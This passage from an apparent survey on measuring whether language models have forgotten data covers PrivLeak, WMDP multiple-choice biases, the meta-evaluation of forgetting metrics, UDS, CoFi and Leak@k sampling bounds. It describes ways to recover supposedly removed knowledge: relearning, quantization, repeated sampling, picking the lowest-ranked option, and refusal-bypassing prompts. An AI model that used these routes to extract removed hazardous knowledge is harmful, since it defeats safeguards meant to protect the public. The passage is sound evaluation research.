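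MUSE's privacy score, *PrivLeak*, builds on membership inference, which scores each text by how familiar it seems to the model. The simplest version uses the prediction error, which tends to be lower on text the model has seen. The tester runs it on forget-set texts and on held-out texts that the model never trained on. AUC is then the probability that a random forget-set text looks more familiar than a random held-out one, and 0.5 means that the test can't tell them apart. PrivLeak compares two such values:

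PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained reference) / AUC of retrained reference

The goal is a score of zero. If the reference has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.8 scores 0.6 and one with 0.2 scores −0.6. (The signs are reversed if the test gives familiar texts low scores.) In the first model, traces of the forget set remain. In the second, the forget set looks less familiar than text the model has never seen, so it can also be identified.

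PrivLeak's reliability depends on its held-out texts. If the forget set contained older news articles and the held-out set newer ones, the test could partly be detecting the difference in dates. A good result also may not last. Dorna and colleagues cite a case in which the verdict flipped after a change to the model that added no knowledge.

### Multiple choice and the order of the options

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives the score as

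accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

where N is the number of questions, y_i is the correct option and ŷ_i is the option to which the model gives the highest probability. The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

In this test, the software counts the model's most probable option as its answer, even if the probabilities of all four options are small. The model doesn't have to write anything, so one that would have produced gibberish or refused to answer still counts as having chosen an option.

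*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the position of the correct answers can change an unlearning score. The score is 100 minus the percentage of correct answers. With the options in their original order, gradient difference scored 76.0, meaning that the model got 24% right. When the researchers moved correct answers from position A to position D without changing the model, the score rose to 100, meaning that it got nothing right.

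According to Liao and colleagues, the unlearned model produced nearly the same gibberish for every question. Its probabilities for the four answer letters therefore hardly changed between questions, and A was always the most likely. Such a model is right only when the correct answer is A, so its accuracy falls to zero when all the correct answers are moved to other letters, regardless of what it knows about biology.

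Liao and colleagues add that the effect arises when most of the correct answers are at A, but a model that always chose A would then have got most questions right, and this one got 24%. The figures make sense if about a quarter of the correct answers were at A, as in a balanced test, and the researchers moved those to other positions. Another of their results suggests that the models ignored the questions. Gradient ascent and gradient difference had identical scores to four decimal places on the biology questions, and again on MMLU, as they would if both models picked the same letter every time.

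Rotating the options largely solves the problem. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes asking each question once per rotation, so that every option appears once in each position. A model that always answers A then picks each option once and scores 25%, while a model that can identify the correct answer chooses it wherever it appears. The average alone can't distinguish a model that ignores the question from one that reads it and guesses, so the tester should also report how often the chosen option changes with the order.

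*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten questions with the answer options in all 24 possible orders. Before unlearning, the model got 227 of the 240 versions right, or 94.6%. Afterwards it got 114 right, or 47.5%. This is still nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that much of the knowledge remained, but ten questions are too few to say how much remains in general.

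The score also depends on how the tester reads the answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. One model unlearned with NPO scored 0.67 when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters, and 0.90 when they searched its written reply for the correct letter. The second score was higher because the model's replies listed several letters, so a damaged model looked as if it had forgotten much less.

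### Written answers instead of letters

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers with written answers for twelve unlearning methods, using WMDP's biology questions and Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct. It scored written answers with an *entailment score*, the share of replies from which the correct answer follows, as judged by a second language model. A low score is meant to show forgetting.

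One example asks about a risk of obtaining virus particles. The original model correctly chose B. After unlearning with either NPO or RMU, the model chose D, so both methods passed the multiple-choice test on this question. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

Fan and colleagues also found that the two methods changed the letter probabilities differently. NPO pushed the raw scores of all four letters close to zero and made them almost equal, while meaningless tokens received the highest scores. RMU kept the letters' scores at about their usual level but changed their order. The two models had nearly the same accuracy across the test, 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU, so they would have seemed equally successful if judged by multiple choice alone.

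Scoring written answers changed the results most for methods that train a model to refuse. On multiple choice, these methods seemed to forget much less than the others. That may be because the test gives a model no way to refuse, so a model that has learned to decline such questions can still give the correct letter the highest probability. On written answers, their results varied widely. The best was DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, and it also kept nearly all of the original model's ability to follow instructions and solve school mathematics problems. MMLU, also multiple choice, had not shown that advantage.

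However, scoring written answers can count nonsense as successful forgetting. A string of "@nate" gets a perfect entailment score because the correct answer doesn't follow from it. NPO and related methods, which push a model's predictions away from the original, generally did best on both forgetting scores, but tests of retained ability that required written answers showed the damage they had done. When Fan and colleagues averaged the scores of both kinds and weighed forgetting against retained ability, methods that disturb activations, such as RMU, came first, and NPO and related methods came last.

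Despite its name, the written test, Open-QA, still listed the answer options in each question. Each prompt also began with two examples of the desired format, such as "C. tiger", to keep replies within A to D. The comparison therefore shows the difference between reading a model's probabilities and reading its text, but not whether the model could recall the answer without seeing it among the options.

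Liao and colleagues use a language model as a judge instead. It scores each reply from 0 to 10 on avoiding the target, on refusing clearly and on offering the user something else. On WMDP's biology questions, where lower accuracy counts as better forgetting, gradient difference tied for the best accuracy but got zero from the judge on all three criteria. Their own method, TRU, scored between 6.5 and 7.8 with the judge, although its accuracy was about nine points higher. But TRU trains a model to refuse and suggest another topic, which is what the judge rewards. A reference model retrained without the target data would probably score badly, because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

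### Which scores can move between tasks

A score can serve as a common measure only if testers can compute it on every task in the comparison. When choosing candidate scores, Wang and colleagues therefore left out any that need a retrained model, hand-written multiple-choice questions, GPT as a judge, or a detector built for one task.

| What the tester needs besides the model | Scores | Where the tester can use them |
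|---|---|---|
| Only the forget set | Answer probability, perplexity, ROUGE-L recall, exact memorisation, extraction strength | Any task with a definite text to forget |
| A retrained reference, paraphrases and wrong answers | Forget quality | TOFU and similar tasks |
| A retrained reference and held-out texts | PrivLeak | MUSE, and TOFU with suitable held-out data |
| A hand-made test | Multiple-choice accuracy, truth ratio | Tasks for which someone has written the options or wrong answers |
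| A classifier or judge | The rate of harmful replies in Yao and colleagues, entailment score, Liao and colleagues' ratings | Tasks that match what the classifier or judge can assess |

Forget quality can be used on datasets other than TOFU. *TULIP* uses it on questions about invented sales contracts, where the researchers removed 20 questions and answers about one contract and kept the rest. The measure can't be used on WMDP, which has no retrained model to compare against.

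Scores that need only the forget set can be used on the widest range of benchmarks, but the same value can mean different things on each. An extraction strength of 0.2 on the Solheim answer means that the model can produce the last two words. On a 500-token passage from a novel, it means that the model can reproduce the last 100 tokens, which would matter much more to a publisher. On WMDP, a tester could compute the score on the biology papers and code that the benchmark supplies for unlearning. But a model may be able to answer questions about the science without having memorised those papers, and its extraction strength would then be low even before unlearning.

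### Why the lowest score is not always the goal

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the goal of matching the retrained reference as

p_unlearned = the p that minimises D(p, p\*)

where p is a model's output distribution, p\* is that of the reference and D is any measure of distance between the two. Nothing in this formula asks for a score of zero. The retrained reference in the Solheim example has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.8 because it uses the same sentence pattern, and a model that scored zero would have lost ordinary English along with the birthplace. The reference could also guess from her surname that Solheim is Norwegian. Asked which language she writes in, it would often be right without having read a word about her. An unlearned model that never gave the right answer would be further from the reference than one that sometimes did.

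Testers who want removal therefore need to report the reference's score beside the unlearned model's. On WMDP, their only reference is the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses at random will usually score between about 23% and 27% on the biology questions and between about 21% and 29% on the smaller chemistry set, so differences within those ranges are not evidence that one method forgets more than another.

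A score far below chance can be evidence of knowledge, since a model has to distinguish the correct answer from the others to avoid it consistently. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) checks for this by ranking all four options by how likely the model rates them and recording how often the correct one comes last. If it nearly always comes last, accuracy is close to zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can recover the answers by picking the lowest-ranked option.

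## Testing whether a metric detects knowledge

To find out which forgetting metrics to trust, researchers run them on models whose training history they know, a method called *meta-evaluation*. Running several metrics on an unlearned model doesn't settle this, because nobody knows what that model still contains. Dorna and colleagues used meta-evaluation to test twelve metrics for two properties. *Faithfulness* is how well a metric separates models that hold the target knowledge from models that never had it. *Robustness* is how far a metric's conclusion still holds after later changes to the model.

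All their models are copies of Llama-3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. The forget set is TOFU's largest, which covers 20 authors. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more of the knowledge remains.

### Sixty models with a known history

Thirty of the models trained on the target facts and thirty did not. Each group used three versions of the training data.

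| | Models trained on the facts | Models never trained on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | TOFU's own questions and answers | TOFU without the 20 authors |
| Version 2 | The same answers in other words | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Version 3 | Long biographies containing the same facts | Biographies of random celebrities |

Dorna and colleagues trained each version at five learning rates and saved the model after 5 and 10 passes through the data, giving 30 models per group.

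The second and third versions help identify metrics that respond to wording, as ROUGE did in the Solheim example. Models trained on wrong answers have learned the questions and sentence patterns but not the facts. Models trained on biographies may know the facts but word them quite differently.

The faithfulness score is an AUC, the same statistic that PrivLeak uses:

faithfulness = P(a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it)

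Pairing each model in one group with each model in the other gives 900 pairs, and a metric's score is the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Random ordering would score about 0.5, and perfect ordering would score 1. ROUGE scored 0.79, so it put about 190 pairs in the wrong order, while extraction strength scored 0.92 and put about 70 in the wrong order.

For each metric, the researchers also found the cut-off that best separates the two groups. A model that scores below it counts as unlearned by that metric.

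### Scores before and after a change to the model

The robustness test starts from about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods with varied settings. Dorna and colleagues discarded those that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, since nobody would deploy them. They also discarded models that scored above the metric's cut-off, which left only usable models that counted as unlearned by that metric.

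They then changed each model and scored it again. One change was *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower precision, here 4 bits each. This adds no knowledge, so a rise in the score suggests that the metric had failed to detect knowledge the model already had. The other change was *relearning*, one more round of training on the forget set. The score should rise after relearning, but no faster than it does for the retrained reference, which had not been trained on the forget set before.

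Write m for the score before the change, m′ for the score after it, and Δ for m′ − m. The two formulas are

Q = min( m / m′, 1 )

R = min( Δ_reference / Δ_unlearned, 1 )

The original paper has the numerator and denominator of the first formula swapped. The version here comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), and it fits the stated purpose. If quantization raises a score from 0.2 to 0.4, Q is 0.5. If relearning raises the reference's score by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.25.

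Dorna and colleagues combine the results with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower of its two values. They apply it first to Q and R and then to the result and faithfulness. Extraction strength has a faithfulness of 0.92, a Q of 0.95 and an R of 0.68, so

robustness = 2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / (0.95 + 0.68) = 0.79

overall = 2 × 0.92 × 0.79 / (0.92 + 0.79) = 0.85

which matches the published figure. These are the results for six of the twelve metrics:

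| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from prediction error | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

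Extraction strength ranks first because it does not score poorly on any of the tests. Membership inference is almost as good as the truth ratio at separating models that have the knowledge from models that don't, but quantization alone can reverse its result. ROUGE scores hardly rise under quantization, but ROUGE separates the two groups less accurately, and after relearning its scores rise much faster in unlearned models than in the reference model.

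The harmonic mean is meant to stop a metric from scoring well on one property alone. Dorna and colleagues give the example of a metric that always returns the same value, which would be robust but entirely unfaithful. However, its AUC, the measure of faithfulness, would be 0.5 rather than zero. If we count its robustness as 1, its overall score is 0.67, which is higher than two of the four membership inference scores and equal to a third. Rescaling the AUC so that chance performance scores zero would fix this.

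Small differences in faithfulness also mean little. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if the models were independent, and they aren't, because each group comes from only 15 training runs, each saved twice. The truth ratio's lead over extraction strength could easily be due to chance.

Training a model on a fact does not guarantee that it learns the fact. Some of the thirty "knowing" models were trained at a low learning rate for only five passes. If any of them failed to learn the facts, a perfectly accurate metric would be penalized for its correct results on those models.

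### An earlier test based on correlation

Wang and colleagues had already compared metrics by their resistance to change, but without models of known history. They argued that it is unrealistic to expect a score to stay the same after someone has interfered with the model. What matters is that the models keep their order, so that the one that seemed to have forgotten most still does. They therefore plotted each model's score before a change, x, against its score afterwards, y, and computed the Pearson correlation:

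r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Their models started from Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, with three sizes of TOFU forget set and four unlearning methods. They measured the effect of four changes: prompts designed to bypass a refusal, an extra readout attached to the middle layers, a little retraining, and random replacement of 5% of the tokens in the text used for scoring.

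Retraining disturbed the scores most. Extraction strength was the most robust to it, and ROUGE was the least. Extraction strength was also the most robust to the middle-layer readout, where the correlation for perplexity on retained data turned negative. The other two changes disturbed the scores less, and extraction strength was slightly less robust to them than perplexity was.

The correlation test and the formulas of Dorna and colleagues can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before quantization and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 after it. The correlation is 1, because the order and spacing of the scores haven't changed. The average Q is only 0.32, because every model now appears to know much more than the metric first indicated. The correlation may be enough for choosing between methods, but certifying that a particular model has forgotten requires Q.

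A high correlation also doesn't show that a metric measures knowledge. A score based on reply length might rank models in the same order before and after every change. Dorna and colleagues added the faithfulness test for this reason, and they judge relearning against the retrained reference instead of expecting the scores before and after it to fall on a straight line.

Both groups still recommend extraction strength. This may be partly because prompting a model with the start of an answer can elicit knowledge that the question alone doesn't, and an exact completion is hard to produce by luck. The score also depends on which token is most likely, not on its exact probability, so small changes to the weights often don't affect it.

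But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because both groups used TOFU, where the target is a fixed text that the model learned word for word or nearly so. The same score could do much worse on WMDP, where a model needn't have memorised any particular text. Dorna and colleagues also warn that nobody has shown the score to cover every aspect of unlearning. In particular, it can't detect when a model has been pushed too far from the reference.

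Neither test shows why a score jumps after relearning. The metric may have missed knowledge the model still had, or the unlearning method may have left the model unusually easy to retrain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are hard to separate, so they average over several methods and models in the hope that the methods' quirks cancel out.

### When a falling score counts as stability

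Lee and colleagues object that the formulas for Q and R penalise a metric only when its score rises too much. Quantization can also make a model write worse, and its ROUGE score then drops even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Under the original formula that metric gets full marks for stability. They propose versions that penalise movement in both directions:

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / ( |m′| + |m| )

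R = 1 − |Δ_unlearned − Δ_reference| / ( |Δ_unlearned| + |Δ_reference| )

The revised formula gives a score that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 a Q of 0.67 instead of 1, and a score that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 a Q of 0.67 instead of 0.5. It therefore penalizes false drops more and returning knowledge less, although returning knowledge is arguably the more dangerous error.

The new R also gives odd results when relearning barely changes the scores. If relearning raises the reference's score by 0.01 and lowers the unlearned model's by 0.01, R is zero. If the scores rise by 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, R is 0.67, even though the gap between the models grows by ten times as much.

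Lee and colleagues applied these formulas to 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, again using the 1B Llama model and the TOFU task. Some of the metrics are based on the model's internal activations. *Logit lens* converts each layer's activations into word predictions as if they came from the final layer. *CKA* compares the overall geometry of two models' activations. Lee and colleagues developed the *unlearning depth score* (UDS) themselves.

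| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Membership inference from prediction error | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
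| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Extraction strength is still the best of the metrics that need only the model's output, even though the formulas and the pool of unlearned models both changed. The truth ratio is again the most faithful of these metrics but again does badly under relearning.

The quantization score for membership inference changed much more, from 0.48 to 0.935. The new formula alone can't explain this, because a metric that averaged 0.48 under the old formula could reach at most 0.65 under the new one on the same models. The choice of models probably accounts for most of the rest. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, where quantization tends to undo the most unlearning, while Lee and colleagues describe no such restriction. Membership inference may therefore be fragile mainly for lightly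 modified models, and an audit that reports a single average across models would not show this.

### Measuring what is left inside the model

UDS tests whether the original model can still use what the unlearned model computes. The test starts with a question and its true answer, which contains a short span stating the fact, such as "historical fiction" for an author's genre. The original model reads the text, and the tester records the log-probability the model assigns to that span.

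The tester then repeats the reading, but at one layer replaces the original model's activations with those of the retrained reference, at the positions where the model is about to predict the fact. The original model's later layers compute the prediction from these replaced activations. The log-probability falls by an amount Δ₁ because the reference never learned the fact. Using the unlearned model's activations instead gives a second fall, Δ₂. If unlearning removed the fact at that layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁, but if the fact is still there, the later layers can use it and Δ₂ stays near zero.

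Dividing one by the other gives the share erased at each layer:

erased = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

UDS = Σ(Δ₁ × erased) / ΣΔ₁

The sums include only the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05, and layers that carry more of the fact count for more. The final score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference.

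In the "historical fiction" example, the model had been trained to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, Δ₁ was 1.299 and Δ₂ was 0.299, so only 23% of the fact was gone. Over all layers, UDS was 0.209, while logit lens gave 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain that logit lens reads each layer with a fixed decoder, so it counts a change in how the model encodes a fact as loss of the fact. The later layers of the original model can still decode the changed encoding.

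UDS can also vary greatly between types of question within one model. In a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning to answer "I don't know", UDS averaged 0.624 on yes/no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type, including names, book titles and biographical details. The researchers suggest this is because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated to a person's name.

One check used models with partial knowledge. TOFU includes models trained without 10%, 50% or 100% of the target authors. At 1B parameters, their UDS scores were 0.153, 0.496 and 1. The last score is 1 by construction because that model is the reference, but the other two are close to the expected 0.1 and 0.5. With an 8B model, those two scores were 0.101 and 0.455.

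UDS came first in a test that its inventors ran using formulas they had revised, which is a reason for suspicion. It also has access to a retrained reference, which most of its competitors lack. That advantage can't fully explain the result, because the faithfulness of the membership inference scores hardly changed when Lee and colleagues gave them the same reference.

The more serious limits are on where UDS can be used. It needs answers that contain a short, identifiable fact, and its original evaluation covered only TOFU. It can't detect a model pushed beyond the reference, because the ratio is capped at 1. Without a retrained reference, a tester can still average Δ₂ alone. Across the 150 models, this gave nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.994), but the average no longer shows how close a model is to complete removal.

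### Whether internal measures travel across tasks

An internal measure might work well for comparing tasks because it doesn't depend on how a benchmark words its questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tests such a measure with twelve unlearning methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE. It uses four models, but runs the largest, Qwen3-32B, only on WMDP and the books part of MUSE.

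Their main measure, CoFi, tracks how sensitive the prediction error on a set of texts is to each weight. For weight i this is

F_i = average over the texts of (∂ loss / ∂θ_i)²

and CoFi is the size of the change in all these values after unlearning, as a percentage of their original size. The researchers compute it for three kinds of text: the target, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. Well-aimed unlearning should change the first most. They sort each result into one of four classes: almost no change anywhere, change concentrated on the target, as much or more change in the neighbouring field, and change that reaches general text.

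On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, only RMU was in the second class. Its CoFi was 7.05% on the target, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text. The 95% intervals for the target and neighbouring text overlap, so even RMU's classification is uncertain. NPO changed neighbouring text about twice as much as the target, and gradient ascent changed general text the most.

The same method can fall into different classes depending on the model and dataset. RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B, concentrated on the target in the Llama models, and affected neighbouring text at least as much as the target in Zephyr-7B. NPO affected the neighbouring field on WMDP, but with the same Llama model on MUSE's books it was sharply focused, at 13.29% on the target and 0.03% on neighbouring text.

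On TOFU and on MUSE's news articles, most runs produced almost no change. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that removing a few recently learned facts may require only a tiny adjustment, but that the method may also have failed. The tester can't tell which from CoFi alone and has to go back to the model's answers.

CoFi's internal results also don't predict those answers well. Across the twelve methods, the gap between target and neighbouring text in CoFi had a correlation of −0.13 with the same gap in lost accuracy, which is effectively none. For DPO, CoFi measured a 17.82% change on neighbouring text, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6%. Either CoFi detected damage that the questions missed, or the weights changed in ways that didn't matter.

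Relearning results give some reason to think that CoFi carries information, but a large internal change does not indicate lasting removal. Among eleven WMDP models, those with a larger change on the target tended to regain more of their lost accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. RMU's model regained 27 percentage points. Models with heavy damage on general text regained almost nothing because they had already collapsed. The robustness test therefore needs the usefulness filter, without which a collapsed model would appear to be a case of successful unlearning that the metric had measured correctly.

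No one has tested CoFi itself for faithfulness. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested a metric that uses the same squared gradients in a different formula. It separated their two groups with an AUC of only 0.712. Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that CoFi detects knowledge, and they note that there is no ground truth for where a model stores it. CoFi is better suited to flagging models for further testing than to use as a common forgetting score.

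### The same audit for models that see images

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to models that handle images as well as text. It tested thirteen metrics for faithfulness, using models with controlled exposure to the target, and for robustness to quantization and relearning. BLEU had the best overall score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which TOFU uses for forget quality, was the most faithful but less robust.

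The procedure transfers, but the ranking of metrics doesn't seem to. ROUGE compares wording much as BLEU does, but it ranked in the lower half of both text audits. Chen and colleagues don't list extraction strength among their framework's metrics, so we can't tell from their result how it would have done, though it did best on text. However, the test they found most faithful compares truth ratios, and the truth ratio was also the most faithful output metric in the text audits, though it was weak under relearning.

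Auditing a metric only on text can also miss errors that arise with images. A model may fail to name a person when asked in words but still name her when shown a photograph. Chen and colleagues warn that a score averaged over both kinds of prompt can hide this, so a metric that passes the audit on text questions needs a separate test on questions with pictures.

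## Scoring many answers instead of one

Researchers usually compute scores for written answers, such as ROUGE, only on the greedy answer to each question, which the model produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. Deployed chatbots typically sample each token at random according to its probability instead, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that testing only the greedy answer can miss what users will see. Their conference slides describe a model that has unlearned Harry Potter. Its greedy answer to a question about Harry's best friends is "Frank and Sarah", but sampling sometimes produces "Ron and Hermione".

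A single unlikely token can make the rest of an answer likely. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that should have forgotten the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. The model gave "4" a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but gave the final "0" a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5". These figures are averages over just two answers that leaked the price, but they are consistent with the reasoning behind extraction strength.

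Two settings control how random the sampling is. *Temperature*, T, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and T = 0 is greedy decoding. *Top-p* limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

A model's leak rate depends on its decoding settings. Suppose that at the decisive step a model gives a harmless token a probability of 0.92 and the leaking token 0.08. With temperature T = 1 and top-p threshold p = 1, it leaks 8% of the time. With T = 1 and p = 0.9, it never leaks, however many answers the tester samples, because the harmless token alone exceeds the threshold and the leaking token is excluded. With T = 0.2 and p = 1, it leaks about five times in a million.

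### Putting a bound on the chance of a leak

Scholten and colleagues start with a function h that scores one answer from 0 (nothing unwanted) to 1 (fully unwanted). The tester draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one and uses the scores to estimate how the model behaves in general.

For example, h might be 1 when an answer reveals the forgotten fact, in unlearning, or when a classifier labels the answer toxic, in alignment. In both cases, the tester uses the same method to estimate p, the probability that the next answer is unwanted.

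If S of the n answers are unwanted, the first of their four metrics is

M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B gives a quantile of the beta distribution. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result in statistics. With probability at least 1 − α, the true p is no higher than M_bin. When S is zero, the formula shrinks to 1 − α^(1/n). At 95% confidence, no leak in 100 answers means that p is at most about 3%, and no leak in 1,000 means at most about 0.3%.

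Even if a model leaks in 1% of its answers, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no leaks. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 answers without a leak.

The second metric handles scores between 0 and 1, such as ROUGE. It bounds the probability that an answer scores above x:

M_gen(x) = (share of sampled answers scoring above x) + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

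M_gen holds for every x at once, which makes it much looser than M_bin, which counts the answers above a single cut-off chosen in advance. With 1,024 answers, none of them above x, and 99% confidence, M_gen is 4.7% and M_bin is 0.45%.

The other two metrics bound the mean and the standard deviation of the scores. With 1,024 answers, the bound on the mean is roughly the sample mean plus 0.05. For everyday development, Scholten and colleagues suggest the *ED score*, the mean plus twice the standard deviation, which is simpler but has no guarantee.

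The bounds hold for any output distribution, but they require independent answers, fixed settings and a fixed prompt, and they assume that h is correct. Each bound covers only one question, so in a test with 400 questions at 99% confidence, about four bounds could be wrong. Dividing α by 400 makes all the bounds hold together with 99% confidence, but raises the bound for a clean sample of 1,024 answers from 0.45% to 1.0%.

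### The same test on unlearned and aligned models

Scholten and colleagues ran both sets of experiments with 1,024 answers per question, p = 0.9 and 99% confidence. The first model was a Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound was above 10%. A bound that high requires about 80 leaking answers out of 1,024.

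On TOFU, they unlearned a tenth of the authors from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and scored answers with ROUGE-L.

| | RMU | Gradient difference | Gradient ascent | NPO | NPO with entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mean of sampled answers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
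| ED score | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Sampling did not raise the average score for any method, but it showed how much the scores spread. Scholten and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of leakage risk. That interpretation is doubtful with ROUGE, because differences in wording alone also spread the scores.

The last column shows the paper's own remedy, which adds a loss term that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set, so that the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The remedy also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens exceeds 0.9. The standard deviation fell to zero because the model gave practically the same answer every time. This helps only if that answer is harmless, because a model that gives the same leaking answer every time also has a standard deviation of zero.

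The alignment experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and three models: Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic. On the one request plotted, sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer for all three models. Across the whole set, greedy decoding underestimated the risk. The experiment didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it doesn't measure how alignment training changed their behavior.

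Results from Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest why sampling can leave the average leak rate nearly unchanged in one case and raise it in the other. In one unlearned TOFU model, the greedy answer leaked for 19% of questions. When they sampled answers instead, those questions leaked only 62% of the time, while the questions with a safe greedy answer leaked 11% of the time. These shifts almost cancelled, and the average moved from 19% to 20.5%. If nearly all greedy answers are safe, as with the aligned models, sampling has few leaks to remove, so the average can only go up.

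Developers can also train a model to reduce this probability. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which can leave rare bad outputs in place. Their method, RePULSe, searches for low-reward outputs and makes them less likely. They report that it gives a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of undesired outputs than standard methods.

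### Leak@k and repeated attempts

An attacker can ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. *Leak@k* measures what k attempts would reveal:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent answers and E is the expected value. If the judge only says yes or no, this is the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 answers per question. If c of them leak, they estimate the chance as

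1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. With 20 leaks among 200 answers and k = 2, it is 19%. The estimate is right on average and varies less than one based on a single group of k. In 25 repeats on one TOFU model, its standard deviation at k = 128 was under 0.007.

The tests covered the news part of MUSE, the biology part of WMDP, and TOFU, with temperature and top-p settings from 0 to 1. The results here are for removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama-3.2 1B, with both set to 1. A reply counts as a leak if it entails the correct answer.

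| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy loss | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

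The retrained reference "leaks" on 62% of the questions after 128 attempts, although it was never trained on the authors. Many of these hits must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. One MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The reference produced the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts without having trained on the article. So NPO's 74.5% is better read as 12 points above the reference. Two newer methods, BLUR-NPO and LoUK, score below the reference. That is good if the goal is no leaks at all, as it is for Reisizadeh and colleagues, but not if the goal is to match the reference.

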